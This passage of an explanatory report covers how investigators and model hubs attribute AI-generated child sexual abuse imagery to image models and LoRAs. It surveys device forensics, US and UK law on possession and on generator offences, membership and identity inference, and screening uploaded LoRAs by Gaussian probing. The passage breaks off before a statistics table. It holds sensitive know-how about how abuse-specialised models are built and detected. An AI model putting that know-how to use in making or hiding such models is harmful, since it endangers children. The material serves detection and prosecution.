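Sometimes investigators or a hub have a suspicious model and want to know which base model it came from. Uploaders usually declare the base model, but Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that libraries of open-weight models often have no robust way to check these claims. For a LoRA, the sizes of its tables narrow down which base models it could fit.

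Ha, Ding and colleagues, in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, presented a way to find the parent at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their system gives the suspect model detailed prompts and extracts visual features from the pictures it makes. It then compares the distribution of those features, $P$, with the distribution $Q$ for each known base model, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

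$$J(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A statistical test then determines whether the suspect model is close enough to a base model to be its fine-tune or was trained from scratch.

Ha and colleagues report high accuracy across seven widely used diffusion models and numerous fine-tunes, even when someone had altered the weights or processed the images. They also traced models from popular online platforms. But the method needs many images from each model. The accompanying dataset, *Artifacts for: Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), contains 3,000 images from each of eight base models. The method can't trace a single picture from a suspect's chat messages, because one picture doesn't provide a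 distribution to compare.

Lee and colleagues give a model vague prompts for unusual combinations and record what category of thing it draws. They don't compare images directly because fine-tuning can change their appearance so much. One model might usually respond to a vague prompt with an animal and another with a building, and a fine-tuned model may keep its parent model's tendency even if it draws in a completely different style.

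Ha's comparison should work well for lightly adjusted fine-tunes, because most of their ordinary pictures still look like the parent model's, while Lee's approach may be better suited to fine-tunes that change the style heavily. Both require generating pictures from the suspect model, which is legally risky if it specialises in CSAM, even with harmless prompts. Mai and colleagues still consider model fingerprinting a young field and note that some earlier methods proved easy to defeat. Kale and colleagues add that fingerprinting requires access to the original model, which may be hard to identify when offenders have made the fine-tune.

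Even if nobody ever identifies a fine-tune's author, knowing the parent can show hubs and developers which base model to look at first.

### Source labels in the 4chan study

The largest use of attribution on real abuse material has been on adult NCII. Cui and colleagues found that open-weight model families supplied most of the material on a 4chan board, based on the labels that Hive's commercial detector gave to 13,539 fully generated images and 8,203 videos.

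Taking the top answer assigns every item to a model on Hive's list, even if a model outside the list made it. Cui and colleagues did not test the labelling on images of known origin, so its error rate is unknown.

Totals can be more reliable than the labels behind them. Suppose one family really made half the images. If the detector recognises 80% of those and wrongly gives the same label to 20% of the others, the family's measured share is

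$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

The total is right even though one label in five is wrong, because the errors cancel, which doesn't always happen. If the detector gave the label to 40% of the other images, the measured share would be 60%.

Links shared by the board's users provide a partial, independent check on Hive's results. Cui and colleagues found 4,216 fine-tuned models through links in posts and guides. Of these, 65% were built on two base models, both from the families Hive identified as the leading sources of images. People may download models they never use, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the agreement makes it unlikely that Hive was completely wrong.

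The labels also varied with the person depicted. One base model accounted for 36.4% of celebrity images but only 18.2% of images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many celebrity LoRAs available for that model. This is plausible, but Hive's labels identify base models, so they can't be used to confirm which images people made with those LoRAs.

### From a model to a person

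Even a perfect match to a popular LoRA could leave thousands of possible users. A match to a private fine-tune that only one person is known to have is much stronger evidence of who made the image, because few others could have used it.

Watermarks could narrow the search if different people received differently marked copies of a model. Cui and colleagues relay a proposal to use watermarks to trace harmful images back to the account that published the model. That would help a hub ban the publisher, who may not have made the image. A hub could instead mark each download separately, and a 20-bit mark could distinguish about a million copies. If someone passed on their copy, though, the mark would lead to the first downloader rather than the person who used it to make the image.

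To establish who made an image, police need evidence from outside the image itself, such as account records or the files and logs on a device.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose a test wrongly matches a picture to any model once in 10,000 tries. If police compare the picture with $N$ models that didn't make it, they should expect $N/10{,}000$ false matches.

| Search | Models compared | Expected false matches |
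|---|---|---|
| Every fine-tune on a large hub | 100,000 | 10 |
| Models on one seized device | 5 | 0.0005 |

Even if the true source is on the hub and the test finds it, it will be one of about 11 matches. With nothing else to distinguish them, each has a 9% chance of being the source. On the device, the chance of any false match is only about one in 2,000.

Testing more pictures increases the chance of a false match. If police compare 1,000 pictures with five models, they make 5,000 comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, they should expect an average of one false match every two searches. They can reduce this risk by deciding which pictures matter before they run the test.

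A false-match rate of one in 10,000 is also much lower than any rate the DNA experiments establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate is that low, testers would need about 30,000 comparisons with pictures from other sources and no false matches. They would need to include pictures from the candidate's closest relatives, because an average rate can hide a high rate among those models. DNA attributed about 80% of pictures from a missing model to one of its relatives. If a suspect has one version of a model and downloaded a picture that somebody else made with the next version, a similar test could easily attribute the picture to the suspect's copy.

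The hub search would also be slow. DNA's second stage took about 0.3 to 29 seconds to compare one picture with one candidate, depending on the family. At those speeds, comparing one picture with 100,000 fine-tunes would take between seven hours and 33 days on a single graphics processor, assuming time grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

The evidence supports using family attribution to follow broad trends, provided researchers check the detector on known images and publish its error rates. Family attribution can also help investigators decide which models to examine first. Testing a few models from a seized device is promising when police have the original image files, but a match should count as one piece of evidence alongside what else is on the device. A hub shouldn't remove a fine-tune, and police shouldn't name a suspect, solely because a tracing program ranked one model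 first.

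## Evidence on seized devices and proof in court

A case against someone who generates CSAM at home usually depends on what investigators find on their computer. Prosecutors can use the model, prompts, finished images and training pictures to prove that the suspect made particular images. A few jurisdictions also ban possessing a program specialised for making CSAM, but that offence is harder to prove.

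### What leads police to a device

A model on a home computer sends no data to a company, so police often learn about its user only when the user contacts someone else. In October 2023, Meta reported to NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated CSAM to an account belonging to a minor. According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the user had also explained in messages how he made the pictures with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, whose résumé described him as a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he had installed the model on his laptop, added components that extended what it could depict, and generated hundreds of images.

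In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who, according to Europol, ran a website selling AI-generated abuse material that he had made himself. Customers paid a small fee and received a password. His arrest led to Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation that Europol announced in February 2025. Working with forces in other countries, police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 of them. Europol did not say what first led Danish police to the seller, but payment and password records probably helped them find his customers.

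Border searches are another source of evidence. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new power for border officers to make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains CSAM. Software then compares the files with Britain's Child Abuse Image Database in about 15 seconds. In earlier trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence, a third of it relevant to child protection. The factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers, so these percentages can't be applied to other travellers.

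The scan recognises only catalogued files, so it can miss newly generated images. It may still catch someone who trained a LoRA on recordings of a known victim and kept the recordings. If a traveller refuses to unlock the device without reasonable cause, officers can seize it for a full examination, which isn't limited to known files.

### What investigators may find

Each kind of file on a device suggests something about its owner, but most also have a less incriminating explanation.

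| Found on the device | What it may show | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose base model | The owner could generate images | Most people who install one make ordinary pictures |
| A LoRA specialised for abuse | The owner had a tool for making CSAM | Somebody else trained it, and the owner never used it |
| A folder of captioned pictures | The owner trained a model | The owner downloaded the folder ready-made |
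| Prompts and settings inside an image | How someone made the image | They were already there when the owner downloaded it |
| Dozens of near-identical images | The owner generated them and chose the best | The owner downloaded the whole set |

Model files can contain useful records too. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that analysts can sometimes extract captions and the filenames of training images from a LoRA. If a filename matches a picture on the same computer, that would help link the LoRA to the picture. Mai and colleagues add that training software can record its configuration and a description of the training pictures. They cite a study that found that sexually explicit LoRAs had different training settings from other LoRAs, but they consider it unclear whether such differences reliably indicate misuse.

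Metadata in the images can also help identify the model that made them. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (Kokolaki and Fragopoulou, 2025) recounts an earlier IWF survey of a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The metadata in over 1,000 of them pointed to one freely available model. That is about one image in twenty, which is useful for following trends but leaves the origin of most of the images unknown.

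Missing records prove nothing, because records are easy to remove. A prompt found on a suspect's computer may also have been written by someone else and arrived inside a downloaded picture.

### Telling a maker from a downloader

Investigators can rule out some explanations by comparing dates. If a LoRA first appeared on a laptop in June, that copy cannot have made a picture saved there in March. The order of the files can also help show whether someone generated a picture or downloaded it. Someone who generates images usually makes many failed attempts before getting a picture they want to keep, so their computer might contain 40 versions of a scene, saved a few seconds apart, with small changes to the prompt between them. A person who downloaded the finished picture would normally have only that picture, or a set of files that all arrived together.

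Police could also run the recorded settings again on the suspect's copy of the model. A matching picture would show that the settings are genuine and that the suspect had everything needed to make it. It wouldn't show who made it first, because a downloaded picture with its settings intact would pass the same test if the suspect also had the right model. The evidence is much stronger if the computer also holds failed versions of the picture, which the maker had little reason to share.

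Mai and colleagues suggest that a watermark identifying the model can help investigators distinguish creation from possession when they combine it with other clues from the device. If many people use that model, the watermark has the same weakness as a rerun.

In a June 2026 trial in Springfield, Missouri, data from the defendant's computer showed that he had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as abused minors, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators also found pictures he had altered with photo-editing software and a history of searches for CSAM. The jury convicted him after about 50 minutes. Because he had used a hosted service rather than a local model, and also had abuse images of real children, the quick verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a case built only on locally generated pictures.

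### Private possession in the United States

If the child in an image doesn't exist, the outcome of an American case can depend on whether the defendant made the image or only possessed it. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing and distributing obscene images of minors, transferring them to a minor, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Lee (2026) wrote for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that two Supreme Court precedents required this result.

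In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban the possession of CSAM depicting real children, because the ban protects those children. The government conceded that Anderegg's images did not depict real children, so *Osborne* didn't directly apply.

Prosecutors argued that banning private possession would still protect real children. According to Law.co's copy of the opinion, they said offenders could use synthetic images for grooming, such images might normalise abuse, a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and realistic fakes make it harder to prove a photograph is real. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. It rejected the market argument because, if synthetic images were a perfect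 substitute, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children to make photographs.

The argument about realistic fakes has become much stronger since 2002, and the appeal judges admitted "some misgivings" about following the older decision. Two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted Justice Thomas's 2002 suggestion that the government might have a compelling reason to regulate synthetic images if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people over real ones. The 2002 decision also left open the possibility that stronger evidence would link synthetic images to abuse. But the government mostly repeated its old arguments, and the court's own brief review of the research was inconclusive.

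The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns only wholly synthetic images kept at home. The production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg remained in place, and the court noted that the right to keep obscene material does not include a right to have others supply it. A prosecutor in those states who finds a laptop full of synthetic images therefore has to prove more than possession. Failed versions, prompts and dates may show that the owner made the images.

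### An offence of having the generator

British law takes a different approach by criminalising the tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating CSAM or facilitating its creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a "CSA image-generator". A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a LoRA as well as a complete model. The offence also covers generators of drawings and other prohibited images as well as realistic ones. The maximum sentence is five years.

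According to the government's factsheet, offenders were adapting ordinary models, sometimes by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery, and selling the results. The factsheet cites an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It was already illegal to possess the images, but not the models.

A person accused of possessing a generator has a defence if they can prove either that someone sent it unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The burden of proof is on the accused, so how the file reached the device matters to both sides. Police investigating crime also have a defence, and the Act provides separately for authorised safety testing.

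The offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not take effect when the Act became law. Section 255 lets ministers choose when most of the Act's provisions start, and in July 2026 the official text still listed section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Prosecutors can't apply the offence to anything done before it starts. Section 99 is the counterpart for adult non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and covers making or supplying "purported intimate image generators".

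The 2026 Act extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to written guidance on making AI images, which the offence previously excluded. If investigators find such a guide on the same computer as a LoRA, it may support a separate charge and help explain why the LoRA is there.

### Intent, design and function

The United States has no equivalent federal offence. Three states have passed laws on similar tools, and Mai and colleagues show that those laws use quite different tests.

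| Law | What prosecutors or regulators need to establish |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | Someone made or adapted the thing for use in creating CSAM |
| Texas | The developer or distributor had the sole intent of producing CSAM |
| Tennessee | The defendant knowingly made, supplied or possessed a tool designed for creating CSAM |
| Minnesota | The service lets users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person |

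A LoRA trained on recordings of a known victim, with captions describing the abuse, would fit Tennessee's test fairly easily, because the pictures and captions show what the maker designed it to do. Texas's test includes the word "sole", so a developer who could point to a genuine second purpose might escape liability, even if the model's main use was abuse.

Minnesota's law applies regardless of purpose, so the owner of a website that turns clothed photographs into nude ones can't avoid it by advertising the site as a fashion tool. The law covers people who own or control a service and let others use it, but exempts services that require a user to apply substantial technical or artistic skill. This makes it well suited to commercial nudifying websites. It probably has little effect on someone who trains a LoRA and uses it alone, and it doesn't cover wholly synthetic children.

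Mai and colleagues read the English offence as a test of intention, not capability. The offence does not use the word "intention", but it is hard to see how someone could make a thing "for use for" creating CSAM without having that purpose. When someone only possesses the file, the wording seems to concern the maker's purpose, not the possessor's. Someone who downloads a specialised LoRA could therefore commit the offence without planning to use it. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

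According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose general-purpose models offenders misuse. The offence's wording supports this, because a developer who releases an ordinary image model has not made it for use in creating CSAM, even if the model can do so. If the offence covered every model capable of producing CSAM, it could apply to many widely used models and everyone who has downloaded them.

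The European Union has added a prohibition aimed at companies and other providers. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, the amended AI Act has banned certain systems that generate or manipulate CSAM since 2 December 2026, including those "specifically intended" for it. A separate EU directive would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute such models, but the Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 report described it as still under negotiation.

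In November 2026, Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under generator laws in the United States or in England and Wales. They expect future cases to rely on context, such as where a model circulated, how its maker advertised it, and the prompts and filenames stored beside it. If police found a model without such context, they would need evidence from the model itself.

### Testing for a particular picture

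Membership inference tests whether a model's training set included a particular picture. If investigators could show that someone trained a LoRA on known CSAM, they would have strong evidence of the LoRA's purpose.

The usual clue is that a model tends to make smaller errors on pictures it trained on. As when tracing an image to a LoRA, an analyst can compare the base model's average error in estimating the noise added to a picture $x$ with its error once the LoRA is attached:

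$$\Delta(x)=\ell_{\text{base}}(x)-\ell_{\text{LoRA}}(x)$$

A large $\Delta$ means the LoRA has made the model much better at handling that picture. The analyst needs the picture but doesn't have to generate new ones.

Base models are hard to test this way because they learn from so many pictures that any single one has little influence. A small LoRA may train repeatedly on a few dozen pictures, so it can learn accidental details, such as the position of a lamp or a scratch on a wall, as well as what the child looks like. This overfitting makes the LoRA less flexible, but it also widens the gap between how it responds to pictures it trained on and pictures it didn't. Mai and colleagues report that membership inference works better on small, overfitted fine-tunes, and that LoRAs for CSAM and NCII are often like this. One of the three studies they cite concerned language models, so the evidence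 for images is weaker than it first appears.

A wider gap between the scores for training pictures and other pictures matters most when the test has to avoid false matches. Suppose scores for pictures outside the training set follow a bell curve, and scores for training pictures follow the same curve shifted upwards. The table shows recall for a shift of two standard deviations, which might represent a base model, and a shift of six, which might represent a badly overfitted LoRA. These figures are illustrative and were not measured.

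| False positive rate | Recall with a small shift | Recall with a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 96% |

The test with the small shift has an AUROC of 0.92, but at a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would miss about 99% of the training pictures. AUROC averages over many thresholds that no criminal court should accept.

As with attribution, more comparisons mean more false matches. If police compare a LoRA with a million catalogued abuse images, a false-match rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false matches. If the LoRA had been trained on 40 of the images, the weaker test would find only five or six of them, and these would be hard to tell apart from the false matches. With the large shift and a false-match rate of 0.001%, police would find about 38 of the 40, along with ten false matches.

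The problem becomes much easier if the device contains a folder of possible training pictures. If the folder holds 40 pictures and the LoRA was trained on none of them, a false-match rate of 0.1% would produce an average of only 0.04 false matches. Several matches would then be hard to explain as chance, provided the errors are independent.

They often won't be, because a LoRA that has learned a child's face could produce all 40 matches. Investigators need to compare the suspected training pictures with other photographs of the same child that the LoRA cannot have trained on, ideally ones that never left police custody. Suppose the average improvement is 10% for the folder, 9% for the other photographs and nothing for pictures of strangers. That would be good evidence that the LoRA had learned the child's appearance, but weak evidence that it had trained on the pictures in the folder. If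 the other photographs improved by only 2%, the evidence that it had trained on the folder would be much stronger.

Confirming a false positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unshared photographs of one victim, and police are unlikely to have that many. Researchers could instead train many LoRAs on lawful pictures of consenting adults and measure the method's errors on those models. That would show how well the method works in general, though Mai and colleagues warn that results from lawful substitutes may not carry over to CSAM.

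Mai and colleagues conclude that existing membership tests do not consistently reach the very low false positive rates that legal use requires. For now, these tests are more useful for helping investigators choose which pictures to examine than for proving a charge.

### Testing for a particular person

Police may not have the exact pictures a model was trained on. Identity inference tests whether the training data included any pictures of a given person, so police can use other photographs of that person. Mai and colleagues cite a method for this and consider it directly relevant to both CSAM and NCII.

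The similarity that causes trouble in membership inference is useful here. If a LoRA improves the model's estimates for many different photographs of one child, but not for photographs of similar-looking children, it has probably learned that child's appearance. The comparison matters because a LoRA trained on one red-haired eight-year-old might improve the estimates for others too. A sibling would be an especially demanding comparison.

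Training a LoRA on a child's identity doesn't by itself prove a connection with abuse. One person could train a LoRA on a child actor's publicity photographs for harmless fan art, and another could train a nearly identical one on the same photographs to generate CSAM. Prosecutors may need to show that training combined the child's identity with nude or sexualised imagery, but Mai and colleagues describe doing so as an open technical problem. Even a perfect test for that combination would come back negative in the publicity-photograph example, because none of the training pictures was sexual. The prompts and finished images on the computer would be far more useful evidence.

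Both kinds of inference also need a name or a picture to start from. An investigator can test for a victim whose photographs are already on file. If the child is a neighbour whom police don't know about, the investigator has nothing to test against unless the child's photographs are found on the device.

### Recovering the training pictures

A third approach is to make the model reproduce its training pictures. This could reveal known CSAM in the training set even when the original folder is gone. It would also be easier to explain in court than a difference in error rates, since a jury could hear that the model had produced a near copy of a catalogued photograph.

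Models sometimes memorise pictures. Mai and colleagues recount that in 2023 Carlini and colleagues examined 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples for a diffusion model and found 109 near copies. That is about three in every 10,000, even though the researchers had chosen the examples that the model was most likely to memorise. The result is mainly of historical interest because it concerned an early base model. A LoRA trained repeatedly on a few dozen pictures is a very different case, and researchers have studied it much less.

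Recovering training images usually depends on knowing something about the training data. Some methods need the original captions as prompts, so captions stored inside a seized LoRA might help. Mai and colleagues also cite research that partly reconstructed pictures of a person from LoRA weights alone, but the method needed substantial knowledge of the training data.

If investigators recovered a picture, they could hash it and compare it with lists of known abuse images. A perceptual hash would probably match a near copy but not a new image of the same victim, which would help investigators tell the two apart. Comparing hashes would also reduce the amount of material people had to view.

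A failed attempt to make the model reproduce a picture would prove little, because the model might have trained on the picture without memorising it, or the investigators might have used the wrong prompt. Each successful attempt creates another copy of an abuse image, so only organisations with legal authority to handle CSAM could do this work.

### Whether a model counts as a stored image

If prosecutors could treat a model as a collection of images, they might not need a generator offence. This would matter most in the United States, where federal law has no such offence.

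The argument starts with definitions that already cover more than ordinary picture files. Mai and colleagues quote US Department of Justice guidance that CSAM includes "data that can be converted into a visual image", and Ofcom's guidance for England and Wales is similar. Such definitions stop someone from avoiding a possession charge by keeping pictures in a zip file. A model's weights are also data, and software can use them to produce images.

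A generative model differs from a zip file, which contains particular pictures and returns the same ones to everyone who opens it. The model can produce an enormous range of pictures. If the ability to produce an illegal image were enough to make a model CSAM, any general-purpose model with that ability would qualify, and ordinary users would be committing an offence by having one. A more workable rule would depend on whether someone can recover a specific illegal image from the weights.

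A rough calculation shows why the answer may differ between base models and LoRAs. A base model with one billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes. If it trained on two billion pictures, that leaves one byte per picture, far too little to store them all. A 20-megabyte LoRA trained on 40 pictures has half a megabyte for each, about the size of a compressed photograph. The LoRA has room to store its training pictures, but that doesn't show it has stored them. Most of its weights may describe general features such as a face or a style.

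Some researchers describe training as a form of compression, which seems to support treating weights as stored data. Mai and colleagues note that this work mostly concerned language models, and that compressed information is not always recoverable. They find support in privacy and copyright policy for treating a work as recoverable only if recovery is easy. By that standard, a base model would rarely count as a stored image. An overfitted LoRA that returned a victim's photograph in response to a simple prompt would be much more likely to count, but nobody has systematically measured how many LoRAs do this.

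Even if courts accepted the argument, it would not cover every case. For example, a LoRA trained on innocent photographs of a child contains no illegal picture to recover, however the owner uses it. The generator offence can cover such a LoRA if prosecutors prove its purpose.

### Parts that are innocent on their own

An offender can combine several files instead of using one that does everything. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general editing model combined with a LoRA of one person. Each part has lawful uses, and neither may look like a CSAM generator when an analyst examines it alone. The allegations against Anderegg also involve a general-purpose model with added components.

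One way to study such a combination is to measure uplift, meaning how much each part increases the ability to produce illegal images. Suppose an authorised laboratory records how often a setup produces an abuse image recognisable as a particular child:

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0% |
| Base model with a general component | 0% |
| Base model with a LoRA of the child | 2% |
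| Base model with both | 60% |

There is no single correct way to divide the 60 percentage points between the LoRA and the general component, because the split depends on which the analyst adds first. The LoRA seems responsible for all 60 points if it is added last, but for only two if it is added first, with the general component accounting for the other 58. Averaging the two orders gives 31 points to the LoRA and 29 to the component. The average fairly describes how the parts interact, but it would be a poor measure of guilt, because the general component might be a popular tool with millions of innocent users.

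Which components an offence covers depends on its wording. The English offence includes things made for "facilitating" the creation of CSAM, so it could apply to a likeness LoRA if its maker intended to combine it with other tools. Texas requires sole intent, which would be harder to prove for a component with obvious lawful uses. In both places, a popular component would remain legal unless someone had made or adapted it for abuse.

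Measuring uplift also has practical problems. The laboratory would have to generate CSAM, which few organisations may lawfully do. Mai and colleagues report that, in tests on ordinary images, results get worse as a prompt combines more concepts, and small changes in wording can affect the outcome. A low success rate could therefore mean that the laboratory chose unsuitable prompts.

Analysts could instead measure propensity, or how readily a model produces abusive images compared with other content. A model that returned CSAM in response to neutral prompts would look specialised for producing it. But a combination of parts that are harmless on their own might produce abusive images only when given an abusive prompt, so a low propensity would not clear its owner.

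Records of how the components were used can be more persuasive than tests of what they can do. If a saved configuration loads the child's LoRA together with the other component, and the computer also holds abuse images made with that configuration, prosecutors have evidence of what the owner was using the components for. Those images may also support a charge of making CSAM, without prosecutors having to prove that either component was a generator.

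## Screening uploaded models without generating images

A hub usually has only a LoRA file and the uploader's description of it, whereas police who search a computer may also find prompts and finished images. Running the model would show what it does, but if it makes CSAM, the test creates new abuse images. In 2026 two research groups published methods for inferring, without generating images, what a LoRA was trained on. One group also tried its method on real LoRAs specialised for CSAM.

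### Why a hub can't just run the model

In the United States, trying to generate CSAM is illegal even if the attempt fails and whatever the tester's motive, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing in federal or state law.

British testers have had much the same problem. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that someone who accidentally produced criminal imagery while testing an AI product could commit an offence. A minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

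Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a "technology testing defence" through regulations. Organisations they authorise could then investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool for producing illegal images, and test whether it can produce them. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make it an offence to break them. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would cover tests for CSAM, adult NCII and extreme pornography. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that approved organisations could possess CSAM generators to test them.

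The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence was not yet operating. Parliament must first approve the draft regulations, under the procedure set out in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Even after approval, a hub would need its own authorisation or an authorised partner, and British permission would not protect it from prosecution in the United States.

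The Act's separate offence of possessing a CSAM generator has a defence for anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A hub might be able to rely on this defence while it examines a suspicious file. But the defence applies only to the generator offence, so it would not cover images the hub produced while testing the file.

Generating test images would be a poor way to check every upload even if it were legal. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that Civitai's users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. If a hub made 50 test images for each of 200,000 LoRAs, reviewers would have to check 10 million images, some of them abusive. A harmful LoRA could still pass if none of the test prompts made it produce abusive images.

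### Records in the file

The check that takes the least effort is reading the uploader's description and any training records in the file. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) collected both for 63,288 image LoRAs from one large hub. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and two of them co-wrote Mai's paper on the law.

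About 21% of the LoRAs came from training software that writes a detailed record, including details of the training pictures and how often particular words appeared in their captions. Another 45% came from software that records only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word, which users put in a prompt to produce the LoRA's subject. The rest varied widely. A detailed record could give a reviewer good reason to look more closely at a file, but most LoRAs don't have one.

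Africa and colleagues found few signs of deliberate concealment in the 13,224 detailed records. This is weak evidence that concealment is rare, because anyone hiding a LoRA's purpose has a reason not to leave a detailed record.

Metadata is more reliable for choosing which test to run. LoRAs for different base models change different sets of tables, so each base model needs its own detector. Uploaders named the base model for 98% of the LoRAs in the survey. Of these, 69% were for the FLUX family, 18.5% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and only 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 most thoroughly, but a hub that could screen only its LoRAs would leave almost all of these files unchecked.

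### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar's team, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing. It is named after the bell-curve noise from which diffusion models start. The program:

1. attaches the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt
2. runs the usual steps for removing noise, and records the network's activations (the numbers it calculates internally) at chosen layers
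3. repeats this with many samples of noise and averages the activations
4. gives the average to a small classifier that has learned from labelled LoRAs.

In symbols, the average is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t(\nu_j)$$

where $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ samples of noise, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$. For a given base model, $\Phi$ has the same length however large the LoRA is, so the classifier can compare files of different sizes.

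A single sample of noise produces activations that partly reflect that sample. Averaging removes most of this and leaves the LoRA's general effect on the network. If the LoRA changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, its effect on the activations is roughly

$$H(\Delta)-H(0)\approx J\Delta$$

where $J$ describes how sensitive the activations are to each weight. A change to a weight that hardly affects the network therefore counts for little. A classifier that reads the raw weights has no such guide to which changes matter, and with few examples to learn from, it can easily fix on irrelevant ones.

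The program never sends its result through the decoder, so it doesn't render a picture, but it still removes noise, which can produce a compressed picture that a decoder could display. British and American guidance on CSAM covers data that someone can convert into an image, so a hub would be wise to take legal advice before running the program on suspicious files. Suriyakumar and colleagues could have adjusted the noise to make the classifier more accurate, but chose not to because the adjusted noise might have led the model to generate CSAM, and making the adjustment might have counted as intent to generate it.

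Gaussian probing spares people from looking at pictures, but it takes a lot of computation. With 512 samples and 30 steps, the network runs 15,360 times for each LoRA, which is about as much computation as generating 512 pictures. If one picture takes two seconds, screening one LoRA takes about 17 minutes, and screening 100,000 would occupy about 40 graphics processors for a month.

### Content or training habits?

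A classifier can classify models correctly for reasons that have little to do with their content. If people who make adult LoRAs train them for longer, for example, a classifier might learn to recognise long training. It would then miss a harmful LoRA that was trained only briefly.

To control for this, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, choosing the training settings at random. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing and a classifier using a condensed version of the raw weights both separated the two groups almost perfectly.

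They then ran a harder test, leaving one collection of ordinary pictures and one of pornography out of the training data and testing on LoRAs made from those collections. Both methods still did well. The raw weights worked better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing worked better for SDXL.

Another test checked whether the methods were recognising particular collections of pictures. A method that responds only to sexual content should not be able to distinguish LoRAs trained on two different collections of landscapes and street scenes. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing performed close to chance on such pairs, while the method based on raw weights often distinguished them. For SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to detect some differences between collections.

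Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the raw weights did best on the harder test because of quirks of the collections. That explanation is incomplete, because recognising familiar collections shouldn't help the classifier with a collection it wasn't trained on.

The clearest evidence of a shortcut came from more than 1,000 SDXL LoRAs that the team downloaded from Civitai. Raw-weight classification and Gaussian probing at first separated ordinary from adult LoRAs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.924. But the adult LoRAs tended to change the weights more, and a classifier that used only the size of the changes did about as well as the one that read the raw weights. When the researchers removed this size difference from the test files, the raw-weight AUROC fell to 0.832, while the AUROC for Gaussian probing rose to 0.943. The rise is probably not a real improvement, but Gaussian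 probing clearly didn't depend on the size of the changes.

### The test on real CSAM LoRAs

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the classifier on LoRAs specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the files throughout, and the researchers neither held them nor generated anything illegal. For comparison, the researchers used around 1,000 ordinary and adult LoRAs from Civitai. The classifier labelled each LoRA as ordinary, adult or CSAM, and it labelled every CSAM LoRA correctly.

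A method with 100% recall on so few files could still have a much lower true recall. If it misses a share $q$ of CSAM LoRAs, its chance of catching all $n$ in a test is $(1-q)^n$. The table gives the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%.

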